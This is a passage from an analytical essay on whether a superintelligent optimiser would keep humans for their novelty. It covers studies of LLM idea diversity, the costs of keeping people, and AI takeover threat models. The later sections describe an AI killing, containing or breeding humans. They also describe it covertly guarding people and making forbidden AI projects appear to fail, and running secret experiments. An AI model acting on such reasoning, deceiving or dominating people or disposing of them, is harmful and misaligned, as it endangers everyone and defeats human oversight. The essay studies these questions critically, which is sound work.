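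The AI system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, with instructions to avoid titles it had already used, but only about 200 were not close duplicates of earlier ones. The share of new ideas in each batch kept falling. For comparison, 4,000 random draws from a pool of 10,000 equally likely ideas would give about 3,300 different ones. Nobody asked human experts for 4,000 ideas on one topic, so the study can't show how much sooner the AI ran out than people would have.

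In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on a project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

| | Novelty before | Novelty after | Overall score before | Overall score after |
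|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure that both studies used. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects the difference was not statistically significant. Novelty as judged from a proposal was therefore a poor guide to experts' judgments of the finished work. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

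Newer models still seem to favour a narrow range of ideas. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) collected 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that probably inspired it, gave nine AI models the titles and summaries of those earlier papers, and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and AI ideas into seven types by the research gap each addressed.

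About 12% of the human ideas set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 47% to 64% of the AI models' ideas. Chen and colleagues measure variety with normalised entropy, which is 1 if all seven types are equally common and 0 if there is only one type. The human ideas scored 0.926 and the models' ideas scored 0.550–0.758. Those scores are equivalent to about six equally common types for the humans and three or four for the models.

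Part of this large difference may come from the study's design. Chen and colleagues instructed the models to look for gaps across the papers provided, which could encourage them to propose connections. They also compared each model with thousands of research teams. A fairer comparison might use one model and one team, or thousands of teams and a large collection of very different AI systems. Combining the nine models tested would probably not eliminate the difference, since all nine leaned the same way.

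### Similarity between models

Using several AI models adds little variety if they all produce similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They report detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers to the same request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same motto word for word when asked for one about success and wealth.

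By comparison, answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1–0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this is far too easy a test, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but much less than the original comparison suggested. The criticism may also apply to the 4,000 research ideas, because Si and colleagues counted ideas with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates, though they used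 different software and chose the threshold after inspecting examples.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers still compared it to a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may just be reflecting what people write. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

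### Attempts to restore variety

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether different instructions would help, using five new wordings on 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model to act as a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else.

All five wordings raised the variety of the answers' embeddings, and the poet instruction more than tripled one measure of it. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share that used the most common one fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The share of answers with no identifiable idea also roughly doubled, which makes that count less reliable. The instructions clearly changed how the models wrote but may have changed their ideas much less.

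Training may achieve more, since Ye and colleagues' model Chiron reproduced much of the variation within groups of people. It needed human data to do this, though that data could be stored. The result also covers only variation that people already show, which leaves open whether training can make a model produce a wider range of new ideas.

### Humans or deliberately diverse machines

This evidence may mean that human populations supply variety that current AI lacks. In the earlier example of a single discovery, 50 sources with a 10% chance each had a 99.5% chance that at least one would succeed, but only because they succeeded or failed independently. If 50 AI models are so similar that they all succeed or fail together, their combined chance is still only 10%. Adding a person with an independent 10% chance would raise it to 19%, while adding another similar model would not raise it.

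Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their book's website, in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, that humans are not the best way to get diverse advice. They argue that a superintelligence could design AI minds that would be far more diverse than people and use much less energy. They don't measure this, and their examples, such as chess teams in which a human partner makes a strong AI play worse, are about the quality of decisions rather than variety.

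Their claim is still plausible. People have the same kinds of senses, similar brains, and motives shaped by the same evolutionary history, and a designer could vary all of these. The calculation above also holds if the independent source is a machine. The energy claim is harder to judge. Emulating a human brain would currently take far more power than a person uses, but a mind designed for variety would not have to imitate one.

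The similarity of today's models doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because developers were not trying to make the models differ from each other. Companies compete for the same users and probably train on much of the same text. But the evidence suggests that variety takes deliberate effort. Models with different sizes and structures are still similar, so a designer might also have to give them different information and reward them for different things.

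The designer would then have to work out which differences were useful. Strange minds are easy to make, since a program that outputs random words is unlike any person. The follow-up study by Si and colleagues shows how misleading first impressions of an idea can be, and testing each idea took about 100 hours of expert work. A superintelligence could presumably test ideas faster, but the resources it used would still count towards S, the loss from using a substitute.

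### What researchers would have to measure

To decide between the two readings, researchers would first need a reliable sample of human answers. They would have to give people and AI systems the same open-ended tasks and verify that the people had not used AI, perhaps by supervising them as they wrote. They would also need to compare groups with groups, such as 1,000 people from different backgrounds with 1,000 AI systems deliberately made to differ from one another.

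People would have to judge which answers contained the same idea, since two different ideas can easily have a similarity score above 0.8. Researchers would then have to carry out the ideas in a sample to find out which were useful. Plotting the number of different useful ideas against the number of answers would show which group ran out of new useful ideas sooner.

An optimiser would care most about the ideas that only one group produced. Suppose the tests gave these results:

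| | Useful ideas from people | Useful ideas from machines | Found by both | Found only by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current machines | 120 | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Machines designed to differ | 120 | 200 | 110 | 10 |

With current machines, people would add 90 ideas that the optimiser could not otherwise get. With the more diverse machines, they would add 10, although they were no less creative. Those 10 ideas would still justify keeping people if supporting them took few enough resources.

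A longer experiment could test whether AI systems keep finding useful ideas without new human material. Researchers could give several groups of systems all human writing up to a certain date, then let them learn only from their own checked output and from new measurements. If the rate of useful ideas held steady for many generations, the case for needing new human material would be much weaker. If the rate fell, researchers could give new human work to some groups and other new data to the rest. A recovery only in the groups that received human work would be good evidence that people supplied something the systems lacked.

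Experiments with today's systems can't establish what a superintelligence could design. Repeating them as AI improves would at least show whether the number of useful ideas that only people find is shrinking, and how quickly.

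## What keeping humans would cost, and how they would be kept

Even if some useful ideas could come only from humans, an optimiser would keep humans only if those ideas were worth more than K, the total it loses by keeping them. K has three parts: the matter and energy humans use, the time the optimiser spends working around them, and the risk that they create something that gets in its way. All three can be compared with the gain in the rival example, where studying humans slightly improved a paperclip maximiser's odds against a screwdriver maximiser, a gain worth 0.0001 of everything at stake.

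### Matter and energy

Because space is expanding, a machine that left Earth today could never catch up with the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region it could still reach the affectable universe, and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. If the maximiser took every one of these except the Sun, it would give up

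1 / (2 × 10^21) = 5 × 10^−22

of the total. The benchmark gain is 200 million billion times as large.

The optimiser could also leave the Earth its sunlight and still keep almost all of the Sun's output. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, known as a Dyson sphere, with a gap that lets light through to the Earth. The AI would lose about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output through the gap. Eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, use only 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

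Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that humans are safe. He points out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and that Arnault won't send somebody $77 just because he can afford it, but would need a reason to want to. This is a good reply to people who think the size of the solar system protects us. The novelty argument is an attempt to give an optimiser a reason to keep humans, and since the amounts are so small, even a weak reason could be enough.

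Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives an 85% chance that AIs that had seized power against their developers' intentions would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, because they cared about people or could trade with others who did. It gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the AIs would have a motive and that it would be sufficient. A commenter put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Both sets of figures are guesses, and the author describes the notes as low-effort.

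### Delay

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that the Earth's resources would matter most at the start. An AI that burned the biosphere for energy could launch its probes sooner, and so reach some galaxies before they moved out of range.

The size of this effect follows from the radius of the affectable universe. A signal that leaves a year later will reach about one light year less far, measured in today's distances. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the affectable universe that a year's delay loses is roughly

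3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10

Ord gives almost the same figure, about one part in five billion, in *The precipice* (2020). Freethink's *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* reports that about 160 billion stars become unreachable each year. Out of 2 × 10^21 stars, that is a little under half Ord's rate.

Keeping people alive would delay the AI, because very fast industrial growth could boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere. Redwood Research estimates that avoiding this would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. At Ord's rate, the benchmark gain would make up for about 500,000 years of delay. The AI could lose even less time by wrecking the Earth and keeping people in shelters, or by scanning their brains and running them as software, which might use about a trillionth of its resources.

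Delay matters much more to an impatient optimiser. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.0008 of everything by waiting a month, which is eight times the benchmark gain. Impatience would also reduce the gain, because a contest with the screwdriver maximiser in 1,000 years would matter only about 1/23,000 as much as one today.

Competition has a similar effect. If two equally matched AIs each double their industry every month, and one spends a month protecting humans instead, it will have half as much industry as the other. It might then end up with a third of the resources they are competing for instead of half. That loss of one sixth is more than a thousand times the benchmark gain. A commenter on Soares's post thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover, although a lone AI would gain almost nothing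 by hurrying.

### The risk of a rival

Soares also argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. If there is a 0.1% chance that they will build a rival that takes half of everything, the maximiser's expected loss is

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or five times the benchmark gain. The maximiser would break even only if it could reduce the chance of such a rival to 0.02%.

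This risk is hard to separate from the benefit. The maximiser wants people because they might think of something it hasn't, and that might include a way to defeat it. A population too dull to threaten a superintelligence might also have little to teach it. A poet can surprise people without endangering anybody, but the maximiser in the rival example wants ideas that help one superintelligence to beat another, and people could use those ideas against it.

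The maximiser's reason to kill people would be strongest just after it took power, before it had learned much from them. Later, once it controlled thousands of star systems, a new AI on Earth would have little chance of taking half of everything. Redwood Research also expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because they would find it harder to take over without doing so. It guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

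### Containment

Killing people is not the only way to stop them from building a rival. The same commenter on Soares's post estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to get the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. Taking both figures at their upper limits, and assuming that serious trouble means losing half of everything, the total expected loss is

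10^−12 + 10^−9 × 0.5 ≈ 5 × 10^−10

The benchmark gain is about 200,000 times as large. Another commenter suggested that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that running them would not take many more resources than feeding people.

Soares replies that killing everybody would be easier than monitoring clever people who were trying to escape it. He is probably right, but that settles the matter only if humans are worth nothing to the AI. If they are worth 0.0001 of everything, keeping them is worthwhile as long as the resources spent on monitoring and the remaining risk together come to less than that. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* agrees that a sufficiently dominant AI could safely keep humans with little loss to itself, but says it would do so only if it had absorbed at least some concern for them. A strong enough desire for novelty could take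 the place of that concern.

Containment would also change what people produce. The table shows how this might work. Its figures are invented and given in millionths of everything at stake, which makes the benchmark gain 100.

| What people may not do | Value of what the maximiser learns | Expected loss to a rival | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is off limits | 100 | 500 | −400 |
| Study AI or own large computers | 80 | 5 | 75 |
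| Use any new technology without approval | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| Use any technology beyond simple farming | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The maximiser does best with a narrow ban, because in this example a few technologies create most of the danger, while most of the novelty comes from other work. But if it mainly wanted military ideas, the ban on AI research might remove nine tenths of the benefit. The net gain in the second row would then fall from 75 to 5, and unrestricted humans would still be too dangerous to keep.

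People who knew they were under guard would also behave differently. Musk's curious AI, whose goal is to see how humanity develops, would see only how it develops in captivity. The AI could avoid this by hiding the guards and making forbidden projects appear to fail from natural causes. Engineers would then spend centuries trying to explain why their computers failed, and would hold some false beliefs about physics.

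### Farms and laboratories

An optimiser that found humans worth keeping would still have to decide how to keep them. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Although people are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it had an odd idea of symmetry that only humans satisfied, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones in as little space as possible.

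Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with how farmers keep chickens. Hens are the most efficient way anyone has to make eggs, so farmers keep a great many of them. But farms run mainly to produce eggs have put hens in terrible conditions, because that was the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have also bred chickens to produce more meat, and some chickens now grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Where conditions have improved, it is because some people care about chickens as well as eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would treat humans well only if it cared about humans themselves, and that a love of truth or novelty would not be enough.

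An optimiser could breed people for novelty in the same way. Animal breeders predict their results with a simple formula:

improvement per generation = heritability × how far the chosen parents are above average

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on genetically. If inventiveness had a heritability of 0.3, and the optimiser chose parents two standard deviations above average, average inventiveness would rise by 0.6 standard deviations each generation. If nothing else changed, after ten generations, or about 250 years, the average person would be more inventive than almost anybody alive today.

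Breeding for a single trait tends to reduce variety, so an optimiser that wanted novelty would try to avoid it. The optimiser could instead breed many separate groups to be as different from each other as possible. Dog breeders have done roughly this, and the results include pugs that struggle to breathe. Wanting variety in a species therefore does not guarantee its welfare.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares humans studied by a curious AI to fruit flies, which many scientists find fascinating but which rarely benefit from the interest. He suggests that such an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest in happiness after studying it. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments such as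 timing how long rats swim before they drown.

Alexander doubts that the AI would keep a whole society for study, because it could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. He predicts that it would scan everybody, destroy the originals, and use the scans mostly for crude simulations. An AI that was curious only about things that already existed might even ban people from having children, since children would complicate the world without satisfying its curiosity.

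These possibilities differ in how much of humanity they keep.

| What the optimiser keeps | When it would be enough | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| A small sample | Most people would add little that the sample lacks | Most die |
| A bred population | Output matters more than naturalness | The optimiser controls who has children |
| Stored scans or records | Existing patterns matter, but future ones don't | Everybody dies, unless something runs the scans |
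| The whole population, left alone | Interference would ruin what it wants to learn | People go on as before |

Yudkowsky and Soares say on If Anyone Builds It that an AI that valued its own history might preserve human brains "in amber" or store the positions of people's atoms in a file. The most plausible way they can see for humans to go on existing under such an AI is that its probes meet an alien civilisation that wants to buy a copy of the file. Human novelty would then have value, because the aliens would have no other source of it. But the AI could sell the record without keeping anyone alive.

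### Why bees do better than chickens

Usefulness sometimes protects a weaker species. Farmers who care nothing for bees still pay beekeepers to bring hives to their orchards, because bees pollinate the trees. This arrangement works fairly well for bees for four reasons. Pollinating an orchard by hand takes an enormous amount of labour, so farmers have no good substitute. Hives are easy to maintain, and stings pose little danger. Sick colonies pollinate badly, so beekeepers have a reason to keep them healthy. Bees also have to fly from flower to flower to pollinate, so they can't do it locked in cages.

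Chickens lack the last of these advantages, because a hen can lay eggs in a cage. Some animals are worse off. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) warns that people value rhinoceroses for their horns and pigs for their meat, and that a superintelligence might value humans for something just as unwelcome. How people treat each animal depends heavily on what they have to leave intact to get what they want.

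| Animal | What people want | What they must leave intact |
|---|---|---|
| Rhinoceros | Horn | Nothing, if they want only one horn |
| Fruit fly | Experimental results | A breeding stock |
| Hen | Eggs | The ability to lay |
| Honeybee | Pollination | A healthy colony that can fly freely |

Human novelty could belong in any of these rows. An optimiser that wanted only the patterns already in human brains could take them once, like a horn. If it wanted to know how human bodies work, it could keep people as scientists keep fruit flies. New science is more like pollination, because people usually need education, reasonable health, and the freedom to follow unexpected results and argue with others about them to produce it. An optimiser's need for new science is the best reason to think that usefulness would protect people.

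Even so, discovery may require little freedom. The mathematician André Weil did some of his most famous work in a French prison in 1940. An optimiser could also allow researchers full intellectual freedom while deciding where they lived and whether they had children.

The protection bees get is also limited. It covers colonies rather than individual bees, and beekeepers routinely kill an ageing queen and replace her with one that lays more eggs. It does little for wild insects that don't pollinate crops. It would also weaken if a machine could pollinate trees more cheaply, as the protection of horses did after engines took over their work.

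Van Belle suggests a reason to protect humans that doesn't depend on what they currently produce. Van Belle's "insurance" principle is that a superintelligence would guard older species because it might otherwise lose qualities it couldn't recreate, such as experiences that require a biological body. This resembles the option value of waiting before an irreversible loss. Van Belle is highly confident in the principle but acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for any of the paper's principles.

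### Whether an optimiser would leave people alone

Defenders of the novelty argument have a good reply to the suggestion that an optimiser would keep humans in a farm or a laboratory. If the optimiser wants what people do when nobody is controlling them, any form of control spoils it. Researchers who want to know how wild animals behave don't cage them, because caged animals behave differently. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* uses this reasoning to predict that a superintelligence would watch the Earth without meddling.

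Suffering would continue under this policy. An AI that refused to disturb human history would protect people from its own interference but from nothing else, so it would not help during a plague or a famine, even if it could end either one quickly.

People who want to preserve nature may still want to change parts of it because of their other values. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of parasites whose larvae eat their way out of living animals. If we had the technology, many of us would prefer to change these insects so that they laid their eggs in plants, or at least numbed their victims. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to edit us, perhaps by removing loneliness or music, according to values we might not share.

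Leaving people alone would also conflict with containing them. An optimiser observing human development would have to let people build AI, even though its own safety would require stopping them. If it stopped them secretly, it would still be changing the history it was studying.

The reply has another weakness, which is that the optimiser would not have to leave *everybody* alone. Scientists who want to know the effect of a treatment give it to one group and leave a similar group untreated. For an experiment that compares two averages, a common rule for the number of people in each group is

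16 / d²

where d is the difference the experimenters hope to detect, in standard deviations. With this many people, a standard test has about an 80% chance of finding the difference. Detecting even a small effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people in each group. An optimiser could secretly remove a few thousand people from a world where about 60 million die every year, and more than 99.999% of humanity would go on exactly as before. The interference would spoil only the people it was used on.

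The optimiser could also leave one isolated group alone and experiment on everybody else. The group would have to be large enough to produce whatever the optimiser wanted. A few thousand people might be enough for a study of family life, while a study of how a modern economy develops might take many millions. Non-interference therefore gives people real protection only if the optimiser needs an entire undisturbed civilisation and has no use for experiments. Some versions of Musk's curious AI might fit that description, but a paperclip maximiser probably wouldn't, because it could often find useful ideas faster by experimenting.

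### Domination, deception and disposal

The position paper on the generative ethic accepts most of this criticism. It concedes that an AI that valued people only for their novelty could keep them as a laboratory keeps cultures, and could count a suffering artist who produced brilliant work as a success. It responds with a second value, dignity, which requires the AI to refuse domination (controlling people into predictability), deception and disposal. The AI may still influence people through truth and open persuasion, but it may not arrange their choices so that they feel free when the outcome is already fixed. The paper considers this worse than open coercion.

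To find out how much of the protection comes from these refusals, one can apply them to the treatments discussed above.

| Treatment | Would a desire for novelty prevent it? | Would a refusal prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a productive million and killing the rest | No | Yes, disposal |
| Breeding people to be inventive | No | Perhaps domination |
| Secret experiments | No | Yes, deception |
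| Storing scans and killing the originals | Only if it wants new ideas from living people | Yes, disposal |
| Watching a famine without helping | No | No |
| Letting humanity die out through low birth rates | Yes, if people still produce enough | No |

A desire for novelty alone permits nearly everything in the table. The refusals would require the AI to spare existing people even if they never surprised it again. The wording on domination doesn't rule out breeding people to be inventive, because that would make them *less* predictable. Anyone writing such a rule would presumably want to forbid that too, but would have to do so explicitly.

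The famine shows a larger gap. An AI that did nothing to help would still obey all three refusals, since it would not be controlling, deceiving or discarding anybody. The paper also says that people are ends in themselves and that how they flourish matters. An AI that accepted this would have a reason to send food, but that reason would come from concern for people, not from the refusals.

A desire for novelty does add something in the last row, because the refusals protect people who already exist but do not require that any more be born. An AI that expected new generations to surprise it would have a reason to help humanity continue, for example by making it easier to raise children, but only for as long as it expected this.

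The paper argues that the refusals follow from the idea that irreversible actions are the only true failures, because nobody can correct them later. The argument works well for killing people, but less well for deception, which can end as soon as somebody tells the truth. It also rules out too much. Burning a star's fuel to make paperclips is irreversible, yet few people would object if nobody lived nearby. To tell which irreversible actions to refuse, the AI would already have to care about what happens to people.

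The refusals would also make keeping humans riskier. An AI that could not control or deceive people would have to persuade them openly not to build a rival, and accept the risk that they would build one anyway. If that risk is a 0.1% chance of losing half of everything, the expected loss from it alone is five times the benchmark gain. A paperclip maximiser would therefore have no reason to adopt the refusals for the sake of novelty, and only an AI that already valued people for themselves would keep to them.
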